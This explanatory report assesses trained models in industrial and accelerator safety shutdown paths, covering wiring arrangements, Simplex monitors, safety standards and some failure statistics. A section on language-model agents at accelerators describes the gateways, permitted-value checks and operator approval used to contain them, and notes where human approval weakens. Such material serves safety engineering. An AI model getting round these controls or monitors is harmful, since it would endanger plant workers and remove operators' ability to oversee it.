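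They also created faults on purpose. The system detected a frozen AI accelerator in 2 milliseconds, a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds and a lost heartbeat signal in 52 milliseconds. It took 2 seconds to report a camera fault, because the designers had set that delay to ignore brief glitches. A person can walk more than 3 metres in that time, while only the other board provides protection. Restarting a board took about 40 seconds, which also left only one board working.

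The study does not report how often the network misses a person. It tested the main function for speed and fault handling, and gave detection scores only for two additional tasks, recognising unusual objects and unusual behaviour. Those scores averaged 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the score on one data set was 0.45. The two boards have the same design, so if one fails to recognise a person, the other may well fail too.

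Huang and colleagues describe their work as a path toward Performance Level d and do not claim certification. A certifier would want the rate of dangerous hardware failures, evidence on faults that affect both boards and records of how the software was developed, and would still have to decide how to treat the network's errors. At one demand an hour, showing by the rule of three that those errors alone stay below the limit for level d would take three million detections without an error.

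### A certified camera

At least one learned safety function has a certificate. In *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech company Invanta announces that its NeuraSafe camera sensor meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. Technický týdeník reports that the certificate came from TÜV, a name several testing companies share. When the sensor detects a person in a dangerous zone, it can stop the machine, keep it from starting or sound a warning.

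The certificate shows that at least one certifier has accepted a trained model in a safety function. But it covers only SIL 1, one level below the SIL 2 of Sonair's ultrasonic sensor. In its announcement, Invanta gives no miss rate and does not explain how the certifier treated the model's errors. Fraunhofer IKS is more cautious about the field as a whole, writing in its white paper on person detection that technical and legal problems still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical settings.

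A simpler product can pass its tests on little evidence. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) covers cameras that warn the drivers of construction machines. The German testers place a person in at least 20 open positions and 10 partly hidden ones, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. The system must detect the person every time, within 300 milliseconds. It must also ignore a barrel-sized cylinder, even one the colour of a high-visibility vest.

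The test includes at least 60 detections across both outfits. Even if these were independent, they would show only that the system misses fewer than about one person in 20. The machine stands still during the test, and there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke. Such a test may be enough for a system that warns an attentive driver, but it would be far too little for one that has to stop the machine by itself.

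### Automatic emergency braking

Cars use the same kind of recognition on a much larger scale. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the car's sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. Early systems relied mainly on radar or simple cameras, while newer ones often use trained networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians.

PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US road safety agency NHTSA. In 2025 it estimated from millions of crashes that emergency braking reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. It estimated that the version for pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by only 9 percent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, had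 earlier estimated a 27 percent reduction in pedestrian crashes, with no benefit on unlit roads at night.

This would be very weak as a standalone safety function. A system that prevents 52 percent of crashes has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.48, which is too high even for SIL 1. It is still worth having, because without it the driver would have had all of those crashes.

The braking systems also have weaknesses that don't show in their average performance. Reflective strips on road workers' clothing help human drivers see them, but can make them harder for a camera to detect. In night-time tests that IIHS published in 2025, two of the three cars had more trouble detecting a pedestrian dummy when it wore similar strips.

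In this system, a spurious trip is unnecessary braking, which can cause a rear-end crash. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking while driver assistance was on. In 2024, it expanded an investigation of emergency braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord to nearly 3 million cars. Conventional faults can also cause unnecessary braking. In 2021, Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars because a software update had disrupted communication between two chips, which could trigger false collision warnings and braking.

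### Compared with what?

The case for using a trained model in emergency braking rests on comparing it with what protects people now, rather than with perfection. In many workplaces, that protection is a painted line, a mirror or a forklift driver looking over one shoulder. A camera that detects nine out of ten people behind a reversing excavator would prevent injuries there, even though it would fail every performance level. People also learn to override equipment that keeps stopping for no reason, as the Therac-25's operator did, so a less sensitive device that stays switched on may protect them better. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* promises fewer incidents and fewer false stops from its scheme, but gives no measurements of either.

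EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues that a trained model should not be the system that protects workers, however well it performs on average. It says the protective layer has to follow defined, verifiable logic and keep working when the AI misreads its surroundings. This argument is strong where a laser scanner can detect the hazard, but weaker where no conventional sensor can, because the alternative there is often no automatic protection.

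A model that replaces a proven device has to outperform it. Suppose a scanner misses one person in 10,000 and a camera misses one in 100. If the camera works alongside the scanner and their errors are independent, both miss only one person in a million. Replacing the scanner with the camera would raise the number of missed people a hundredfold, which fewer stoppages would not make up for.

Even an equal miss rate may not be enough if the new sensor changes how people work. Suppose someone enters a fenced robot cell without authorisation once a year. The owner then removes the fence because a camera watches the area, and workers walk up to the robot 50 times a day, or about 10,000 times a year. Each approach is a demand on the camera, so to keep the number of missed trips per year the same, its miss rate would have to be one ten-thousandth that of the protection behind the fence.

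Stopping a humanoid robot may not make it safe. EHS Today notes that a wheeled warehouse robot stays where it is when it loses power, but a humanoid weighing up to 68 kilograms falls over. An emergency stop that cuts the power could drop the robot on the person the camera has just detected.

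## Letting a trained model add shutdowns, block them, or neither

A trained model that misses one demand in 20 can improve a shutdown path or ruin it, depending mostly on how engineers connect the model to the conventional trip.

### Contacts in series and in parallel

Suppose the conventional pressure trip has one contact in the wire loop that holds the gas tank's shutdown valve open, and engineers add a second contact for a trained model. If the contacts are in series, one after the other on the same wire, either can stop the current by opening, so the model can add trips but cannot prevent any. If they are in parallel, on two branches of the wire, current flows until both open, so each channel can block the other's trip. Software that trips when either channel calls for it ("or") matches the series wiring, and software that trips only when both do ("and") matches the parallel wiring.

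Let the conventional channel have a PFD of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 range, and let the model miss 5 percent of demands. In series, the two channels together fail only when both miss:

PFD = 0.0005 × share of those demands that the model also misses

In parallel, they fail when either one misses:

PFD = 0.0005 + 0.05 − share of all demands that both miss

| Arrangement | Overlap between the misses | PFD | Range |
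|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional channel alone | – | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| Either can trip | None beyond chance | 0.000025 | SIL 4 |
| Either can trip | Model misses half of what the conventional channel misses | 0.00025 | SIL 3 |
| Either can trip | Model misses all of it | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| Both must agree | Any | About 0.05 | SIL 1 |

In series, even a useless model leaves the PFD where it was. In parallel, a model that catches 95 percent of demands makes the PFD a hundred times worse. With one demand a year, the conventional channel alone would miss a trip about once in 2,000 years, and the two channels in parallel would miss one about once in 20. (These figures cover only sensing and deciding. Both channels act through the same valve, and no model can close a valve that has stuck.)

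The improvement from 0.0005 to 0.000025 is much harder to demonstrate than the 5 percent miss rate. About 60 demands without a miss would support the 5 percent figure, but the combined figure depends on how the model performs on demands that the conventional channel misses, which are only one in 2,000. Engineers would have to observe about 120,000 demands to collect 60 of those. They can create some in a simulator, for example by freezing the transmitter's reading, but only for faults they have thought of. The prudent claim for the pair is therefore 0.0005, though the true figure may be lower.

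A model can also have a casting vote between two conventional channels. Any two of the three votes trip the plant, so the model can neither stop the plant nor keep it running by itself. Suppose each conventional channel has a PFD of 0.0005, and 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that also disables the other. If either channel can trip the plant, the pair has a PFD of 0.000025 but also produces the spurious trips of both. If both must agree, spurious trips become rare, but the PFD rises to almost 0.001. With the model as a third voter, the PFD is about 0.00007. If the model missed half of the demands that only one conventional channel missed, the PFD would be 0.0005, still half that of two channels that must agree.

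### The price of an added trip

A model in series can still stop the machine when nothing is wrong. A model that makes 50 decisions a second makes 4.32 million a day, so one false alarm per million decisions causes about four spurious trips a day. If the tank needs to shut down once a year, that is nearly 1,600 spurious trips for each necessary one.

The time lost to a spurious trip depends on the machine. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Advanced Light Source, the Californian synchrotron with the language-model assistant, loses at least half an hour and sometimes several hours whenever the beam is interrupted. Dozens of experiments on more than 40 beamlines stop at the same time. Four spurious trips a day would use at least two hours, or about 9 percent of the beam time.

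Designers can make the model wait for several alarms in a row before it triggers a shutdown. At 50 decisions a second, waiting for three adds only 40 milliseconds. Three false alarms in a row would practically never happen if they were independent, but like lost messages, they tend to come in bursts. If each false alarm has an even chance of continuing into the next decision, the rule still lets through a spurious trip about every two days.

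Spurious trips are easy to measure because normal operation provides the test data. Limiting them to one a year means the model can raise no more than one false alarm in about 1.6 billion decisions. By the rule of three, engineers could support that figure by running the model for three years in a mode that only logs its alarms, provided it raised no false ones. Ten similar machines would provide the same amount of data in about four months.

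### When the trip is the danger

A trip can put people at risk even when the shutdown works as designed, because the plant has to start again afterward. Each spurious trip adds another restart, during which temperatures and levels change quickly while operators do by hand what the controller normally does. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 happened while workers were restarting a unit, though that unit had been down for maintenance rather than because of a trip.

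On a power grid, disconnecting one line pushes its load onto others. During the North American blackout of 2003, a protective relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line that had no short circuit, and more lines then tripped in a cascade. On an aircraft, a false activation can injure people. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent the flight computers false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The computers responded by pushing the nose down, and the sudden drop injured more than 100 people.

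These cases are the best argument for letting a model block trips. Whether blocking reduces harm overall depends on a comparison:

spurious trips per year × share blocked × harm per spurious trip > demands per year × share blocked × harm per missed trip

Suppose a conventional shutdown path causes two spurious trips a year and faces one real demand every ten years. A model blocks 90 percent of the spurious trips and, by mistake, 5 percent of the real ones. On average, it prevents 1.8 spurious trips a year and causes 0.005 missed trips. Blocking therefore reduces total expected harm if a spurious trip does more than 1/360 of the harm of a missed one. That is conceivable for a plant with dangerous restarts and quite likely for an aircraft.

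The 5 percent figure is the weak point in this calculation, because demands are too rare to provide much evidence for it. If the true figure were 50 percent, a spurious trip would have to do one 36th of the harm. There is often a cheaper remedy. Many spurious trips come from a single faulty sensor, and requiring two of three conventional sensors to agree would prevent most of those without any training data.

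A block is much safer if a fixed limit ends it. Suppose the tank trips at 50 bar. Engineers could add an earlier trip at 46 bar that the model can block, and leave the 50 bar trip outside its control. If the model then blocks the earlier trip wrongly, the plant loses the benefit of that trip, but the tank is as well protected as it was before the trip was added. A timer can also end a block, as with ITER's countdowns, which plasma control can use but not extend. The sample logic in the forklift application described earlier has no such limit.

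### How an added model can weaken the conventional channel

The guarantee for a model in series holds only while the conventional channel stays as it was. People may maintain that channel less carefully once a second one seems to back it up. If technicians test it every two years instead of every year, its PFD doubles to 0.001. If the two channels' misses were independent, the pair would still be better than the conventional channel alone, tested yearly, but if the model missed half of what the conventional channel missed, the pair would be no better.

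A bypass does more damage. Suppose operators bypass the conventional channel for 1 percent of the time, about 88 hours a year, because they think the model is watching. During those hours the PFD is the model's 0.05. Averaged over the year:

0.99 × 0.000025 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

Losing the conventional channel for less than four days a year cancels the model's entire benefit, even under the most favourable assumption about overlap. A model that trips the machine four times a day gives operators a strong motive to use bypasses, and a switch that disables the model may well disable the whole loop. The model's contact therefore needs its own bypass, and the rules for testing and bypassing the conventional channel should be the same as they would be without the model.

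### Keeping the model outside

In a third arrangement, the model runs the machine but neither adds trips nor blocks them, and a simpler controller takes over when the machine gets too close to a limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that does not have to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers first proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while the system was running. Runtime assurance is the broader name for methods that watch a controller while it runs and intervene.

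At the tank, a learned controller might adjust the inlet to keep the pressure near 40 bar. The monitor has to hand over early enough for the safe controller to stop the rise before the trip at 50 bar:

pressure + fastest possible rise × time to respond = limit

If the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar per second, and the safe controller takes 10 seconds to throttle the inlet, the handover has to come at 45 bar. The learned controller can take any action below that pressure. The monitor doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without proving anything new about the monitor, as long as the maximum rate of pressure rise stays the same.

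Unlike a trip, a handover keeps the machine running, so Simplex is attractive where stopping is dangerous. An aircraft, for example, can keep flying on a simple, well-understood autopilot.

A safety filter intervenes more gently. According to Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, it acts only as far as necessary to keep the system in a provably safe set of states, and otherwise leaves control to the normal controller. One common method, the control barrier function, limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. For the tank, the rule could be:

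permitted rise in bar per second = 0.05 × (50 − pressure)

At 40 bar, the controller may let the pressure rise at the full 0.5 bar per second, at 45 bar at 0.25, and at 49 bar at 0.05. The pressure can approach 50 bar but never exceed it, provided that the reading is correct and the valve responds immediately.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) summarises the drawbacks of both methods. Safety filters solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs and can make it chatter, meaning that its commands jump rapidly back and forth. Simplex restricts the learned controller to states from which engineers can prove that the safe controller will recover. If they can prove recovery from 43 bar but not from 45, the learned controller cannot use the 2 bar in between, even though nothing dangerous happens there. Jäger and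 colleagues give a mobile robot several safe controllers and calculate during operation which states each can recover from. Their design kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and also when the controller in charge had learned by imitating examples.

Another way to avoid needless handovers is to let the two controllers communicate. *Neural Simplex*, an earlier variant that *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reviews, passes limited information from the safe controller to the complex, learned one. This direction is harmless, but sending information the other way could let a fault in the learned controller reach the safe controller, which is supposed to contain it.

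Hess and colleagues fit safety filters into the risk calculation used in industrial standards, which multiplies four factors: how often hazardous behaviour occurs, how likely it is to become critical, how likely the system is to lose control of the critical event, and how likely severe harm is to follow. A filter mainly reduces the third factor. Suppose a learned controller behaves hazardously ten times a year, one case in ten becomes critical, the filter fails in one critical case in 100, and half of those failures injure someone. The result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 injuries a year, or one every 200 years. If the controller were retrained and then behaved hazardously 100 times a year, the rate with the same filter would rise to one injury every 20 years.

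### Transmutex and the cyclotron in Villigen

The Swiss company Transmutex is developing a nuclear reactor that needs a particle accelerator to keep its reaction going, and it wants to automate the accelerator. *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026), presented at a meeting at the SLAC laboratory in California on 17 July 2026, describes the company's approach. A fixed, deterministic safety layer has sole authority to enforce limits. The model deliberately works much more slowly than the machine can react. The system simulates each action before proposing it, and the safety layer must approve the action before it reaches the plant. The model starts as an adviser, then acts under supervision, and acts alone only once there is enough evidence.

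The abstract of the talk describes this design but doesn't report how well it works. It draws on experience at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Villigen, where an experiment has produced numerical results. *Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology* (Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-day campaign in which a learned controller tuned a real cyclotron, a ring-shaped proton accelerator. The model adjusted 14 settings, mostly currents in magnet coils. It learned at about one hundredth of the beam current that the operators used to set up the machine, so its mistakes involved little beam power.

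The team kept the machine's own protection in place and added software interlocks beside it. These fired when a reading became invalid, when beam losses passed a threshold or when the beam current moved more than 20 percent from its normal value. After a first interlock, the software restored the last good settings with a small change. If a second interlock fired within 15 seconds, the software stopped the model until the beam current had been steady for at least 40 seconds.

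Across five configurations of the machine, the interlocks fired 88 times, including 51 times in a single configuration. Only seven firings came after the model had learned to tune the beam reliably, so a controller still learning by trial and error relies on the interlocks far more often than a trained one. Haj Tahar and colleagues judged the results comparable to manual tuning by experts in several operating conditions.

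The experiment also shows a problem with simulating each action first. The team pre-trained some versions of the model on a simulator built from more than 60 days of the cyclotron's records. This helped in one configuration, but in another, with only two of the four accelerating cavities in use, the pre-trained version did worse than one trained from scratch because the simulator did not match the machine. A simulated check would have been wrong in the same places, so approval for an action has to come from limits that do not depend on the simulator.

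### A safety envelope for Hitachi

Between August 2024 and March 2025, Fraunhofer IKS designed a comparable arrangement for Hitachi, for robots that share a workspace with people (*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion*, 2026). A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a worker entered the area in different ways. The researchers trained the arm's path planning by trial and error, which does not guarantee how the arm will behave.

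The team listed the ways such a model can go wrong and chose a countermeasure for each. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* calls the result an "AI Safety Envelope", which protects, monitors and checks the learned function from outside. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each countermeasure raised the share that ended safely, and using them all together raised it further. However, the envelope sometimes intervened when the robot would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable.

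The institute says the envelope turns an unreliable function into a dependable subsystem, which is more than its published results support. The results give the direction of each effect but no rates, and all the workers were simulated. The project's conference paper, *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously describes the measures as effective in simulation and as paving the way for use in safety-critical systems. It also notes that there is little other work on safety architectures for learned controllers.

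### Language-model agents at accelerators

Language-model agents now work at several accelerators, and their developers keep them out of the shutdown path. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago. They say an agent must be treated as "a fallible operator", never as a safety controller. A prompt can describe a limit, but the model may misread it, so the limit itself must be built into firmware, the control system or fixed program code. The existing machine protection and the human operator can always overrule the agent.

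One of their recommendations, a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, resembles the contact in series. The gateway lets the agent read selected variables and write only to those it needs for a particular task. Because the gateway is a separate program, nothing the agent writes can widen the agent's permissions.

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) introduced a framework for such agents that several laboratories use. The agent must write a complete plan before acting, and operators can edit or reject individual steps. At the Advanced Light Source, an operator must approve every write to the control system. *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) adds further barriers. The language model produces only text in a closed environment, a separate program checks each write against a list of permitted channels, values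 and rates, and the scripts run behind network gateways.

The accelerator at the Advanced Photon Source is harder to divide up than its experiments because it has one control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. Du and colleagues therefore keep most of the agent's work there read-only. Where the agent is allowed to act, it mostly starts measurement routines that people have already validated, such as a scan of magnet settings in the injector. There is not yet a way to resolve conflicts between two agents trying to use the same subsystem, but this has caused no practical problem while so few agents have write access.

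Human approval is a weaker barrier than the fixed checks. An operator who has approved several hundred correct scripts is likely to read the next one less closely, and may miss a wrong value in a script that looks reasonable. The list of permitted values always catches a wrong value that is not on the list.

### Limits that nobody can write down

A monitor can enforce only what someone has specified. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes such a monitor on a machine that coats mirrors under the control of a language-model agent. The same interlocks apply to commands from the agent and from the operators' panels. In one test, the safety layer approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts, so by the rule of three it wrongly rejects fewer than about one such script in 210, with 95% confidence. But the layer has no model of the coating process, so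 it cannot predict whether a series of permitted commands will ruin a mirror. Several limits, such as how fast the power may rise, were set by project policy and not enforced by interlocks. Nor has anyone tested the layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

Checks on single values miss dangerous combinations, and this gap also exists in systems where the damage would be worse than a ruined mirror, which hurts nobody. Du and colleagues want the control system to forbid these combinations as well, which requires someone to list them. The variables at the Advanced Light Source alone form over 26 billion pairs. Nearly all are harmless, and experts know many of the dangerous ones, but no list will be complete.

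The problem is worse where a machine works among people. Hess and colleagues distinguish closed environments, where designers can specify every scenario in advance, from open ones, where they cannot. The inside of the gas tank is nearly closed, while a factory floor with visitors is open. A robot's monitor needs data on where people are. As in the camera systems, that data usually comes from a trained network, which may miss someone.

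Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, accept that perception errors will reach the monitor. They recommend that the network report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when conditions are outside those it can handle, so that the monitor can respond. This helps when the network is unsure about an image, but it causes more needless stops and doesn't catch errors that the network reports with low uncertainty.

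### Taking over too late

The other way a monitor can fail is by detecting the danger too late for the safe controller to prevent it. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes monitors that predict the machine's next state with a simplified model and switch to the safe controller if the predicted state is unsafe. If the simplified model is wrong, a controller formally verified against it can still behave unsafely on the real machine.

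The tank's handover at 45 bar was set for a response time of 10 seconds. If the inlet valve slows with age and the response takes 18 seconds, the pressure can rise by 9 bar after the handover, to 54. The shutdown path trips at 50, so it would trip even though the monitor worked as intended. Engineers can leave a larger margin, but each bar they add reduces the learned controller's working range by one bar.

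Transmutex's slow model is a partial answer. If the plant settles within ten seconds and the model changes a setting once a minute, the monitor can measure the result of each change before the next one. Small steps help for the same reason. But a frozen outlet, a burst pipe or a worker running towards the robot can still create a hazard quickly, however slowly the model acts.

For these cases the machine still needs a separate shutdown path. Suppose the learned controller pushes the tank towards its limit ten times a year and the monitor takes over too late in one case out of 100. That raises the demands on the shutdown path from one to two every ten years. With a PFD of 0.0005, the shutdown path would then fail to trip about once in 10,000 years instead of once in 20,000. If the owner had removed the shutdown path because of the monitor's good record, the tank could burst about once every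 five years.

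## What the standards and the law allow

No general rule forbids a trained model in a shutdown path, but under the existing rules, whoever wants to use one must do most of the work of justifying it. Some of these rules are standards, written by committees of engineers, which a company has to follow only if a law, a contract or a regulator demands it. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, can presume that its product meets the matching law. IEC 61508 is widely used but, as Gofore points out, does not have that status under any EU directive. The IEC leaves certification to independent companies, so a lot depends on how the individual assessor interprets the standard.

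### What "not recommended" means in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Part 3, on software, lists development techniques and grades each one for each safety integrity level (SIL). According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Part 3 grades AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

The entry is narrower than this suggests. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it is listed with other ways to design software that can cope with faults, such as retrying a failed step and continuing with reduced functions. Read literally, it covers AI that corrects faults in a running system. At the gas tank, a model could detect that the transmitter has frozen and substitute an estimate based on temperature and inflow. Deciding whether to trip is a different job. According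 to Analog Devices, the accompanying description in Part 7 presents AI favourably, as an efficient aid to supervision in systems with several different channels.

Many engineers still read the entry as a judgment on all AI. Analog Devices does, and *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems* (Perez Cerrolaza et al., 2023) cites the standard for the general statement that AI techniques have not been recommended for safety-critical use. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, instead describes the standard as having no usable information on the subject.

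The literal reading is the most convincing, but it is of limited help to the designer of a learned trip. Even if the entry doesn't apply, no other entry describes a trained model, and the standard's other software requirements still apply. Those requirements assume that someone wrote a specification and can trace each line of code back to it.

Designers can still use a technique that the tables rate "not recommended". *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a note from the Japanese automation company Omron, explains that designers must document their choice of techniques for each phase of the work. If they use one that the tables advise against, they should give their reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor. For a learned component at SIL 2, this means persuading the assessor before development starts, although there is no agreed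 test for a good reason.

Invanta's NeuraSafe, the one certified learned camera described earlier, is certified to SIL 1. That is the only level at which a learned component does not conflict with the broad reading of the table, though Invanta has not said whether this influenced its choice of level.

### The process industry's exclusion

IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508 to process plants, is stricter. Kenexis' *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming* quotes a requirement that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". The exclusion goes back at least to 1996, when ISA 84, the American forerunner of these standards, ruled out AI as a way to achieve functional safety. Kenexis gives the usual explanation that AI is not produced systematically and people cannot understand how it reaches its decisions.

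The requirement applies to general-purpose programmable controllers that engineers configure for safety using one of the restricted languages common in plants, such as diagrams of connected logic blocks. If the tank's logic solver is such a controller, it must not contain a trained model at any SIL. The wording does not obviously extend to a controller that its manufacturer built for safety and certified under IEC 61508, or to a model inside a sensor that the plant buys as a finished product. A plant owner who relied on either gap would still need the assessor's agreement.

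"Dynamic reconfiguration" may matter as much as "artificial intelligence". The term normally means that a system rearranges itself while running, for example to work around a failed part. The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report discusses under that heading a robot that adjusts its network's weights as it learns during operation. On that reading, the exclusion would cover a model that keeps learning even if someone argued it was not AI.

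### Six uses and three classes

That technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is usually called TR 5469. Technical reports offer information and set no requirements, but Myklebust and colleagues, some of whom help write the functional safety standards, expect certifiers to demand this one in practice. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition.

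TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways. The first is by how closely it is involved in a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can lead to automatic decisions | A camera model that stops a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A diagnostic model that warns technicians of a fouled sensor |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can decide automatically | The language model that helped Huang and colleagues write a stopping rule |
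| B2 | Helps develop a function that cannot | A tool that drafts the layout of a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the tank needs a shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A maintenance forecast on a separate computer that only receives data |

Level C also includes AI that clearly adds protection and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A model wired in series with the tank's pressure trip would qualify if the owner claims no credit for it in the risk calculation. If the plant needs the model's trips to reach its target, the model belongs in A1. A model that can block trips, such as the one that mutes a forklift's sensors, also belongs in A1.

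The second way is by whether anyone knows how to check the technology:

- *Class I*: developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's multiplications are an example, because a reviewer can treat them as ordinary code.
- *Class II*: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. TR 5469 places deep-learning models in class II or class III.
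- *Class III*: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

One product can therefore contain parts from different classes. TR 5469 does not name a class III model or define the boundary with class II, but the systems described earlier suggest where it might be. The JET predictor that training reduced to two numbers might count as class I, since an engineer can check it like any other formula. A small network that takes pressure, temperature and inflow as inputs is a plausible class II component if a verifier has proved that it always trips above high-high. A general-purpose language model that decides when to trip looks like class III, because verifiers cannot handle it and no one can list the inputs it may receive.

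A class I component can follow existing standards at every usage level. A class II component also needs an "appropriate set of requirements" at levels A1 to C. For class III, the table has no solution at those levels. Any class is acceptable at level D, where a model may also keep learning in service. At the other levels, all learning must take place during development.

A model's place in class III reflects the state of knowledge in 2024 and is not permanent. If someone finds a reliable way to test a kind of network, networks of that kind move to class II without any change to their weights.

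### What a class II component has to show

For class II, TR 5469 divides the making of a learned component into three stages. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that support those properties, and set criteria for accepting the result. For a camera that stops a robot, the work might look like this:

1. *Acquiring data.* The pictures should represent everyone the camera will meet. The developers could require a minimum number of separate recordings for each posture, type of clothing and level of light that the hazard analysis identified.
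2. *Learning from the data.* The model should recognise people it has not seen before. The developers could set a maximum miss rate on recordings from a factory that they kept out of training.
3. *Producing outputs.* The answer should arrive in time, and the system should recognise pictures unlike those in its training. The developers could set a deadline, and a limit on how many such pictures may go undetected.

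The developers must then connect these criteria to the tolerable risk of the whole machine. Myklebust and colleagues recommend a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. They add that existing functional safety standards do not cover several phases a learned safety function needs, including preparing the data, training, monitoring for drift and deciding when to retrain.

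TR 5469 also assesses whether each technique in IEC 61508 suits AI. Most work for the software around the model, but many do not work for the model itself. Coding rules, for example, suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the trained part. Certified tools exist for only some steps. Developers typically train a network with TensorFlow, a general software package, and then convert it for use with TensorRT, which is certified.

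Tracing requirements is the hardest technique to apply. The requirement "detect all pedestrians" is easy to write, but it doesn't show whether the developers considered a person in a wheelchair. TR 5469 suggests borrowing from standards for conventional person detectors, which break the task into measurable parts. They might require that a certain number of pixels return a value within a specified tolerance. That works for a sensor that measures distance, but it helps less with a network that has to tell a kneeling worker from a stack of boxes, because no individual pixel is enough to distinguish them.

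### The third edition of IEC 61508

In February 2025, IEC sent a new edition to its national committees for comment and a first vote. The draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), uses the same three classes. The standard will apply to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope does not include class III, which appears only in a note stating that a safety integrity level can describe the hardware running software of any class.

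The note could easily mislead a buyer, because a SIL 3 rating for a computer that runs a class III model covers only the computer's own failures.

The draft scope of Part 3, which the British standards body BSI published under the same title, is ambiguous. It applies the part to class I software, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon, with no verb. This could mean that all three classes are included, or the list could be left over from a sentence that excluded classes II and III. Part 1 is much clearer, and a designer would be unwise to treat the Part 3 draft as permission for class III.

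IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. The listing for IEC's final draft (2026) gives no voting result and still describes the edition as in development. The listing also describes the change on AI as a "clarification" of the scope, which may differ in detail from the scope in the 2025 draft. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members work on the revision, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

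TS 22440 is further behind. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as a project rather than a finished document. It describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that guard AI, and for AI as a development tool. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period ended on 11 April 2026. If IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440, it will officially allow class II software in safety functions subject to extra requirements, but nobody will be able to meet them because the document that sets them will be missing.

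TS 22440 will also have to deal with the difficulty of showing that a model rarely misses. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 still lets a company claim the target failure rate for software if it has met all the requirements. If TS 22440 works the same way, a manufacturer could claim SIL 2 for a camera model without measuring how often the model misses a person.

In Gofore's article, Anton Alexeev writes that it is understandable that the new edition gives little detail. Alexeev expects the subject to be ready at about the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and says how much statistical testing is enough remains an open question.

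### Railways and American machinery

*Railway Applications*, an April 2026 draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, leaves the standard's restrictions on AI in place. The draft, from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, lists four problems that current techniques, and those under development, may not be able to solve. Developers cannot be sure that the training data are complete and accurate enough. They cannot see the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered. They cannot easily confirm that the model learned the intended function. Small, deliberate changes to the input can also mislead the model.

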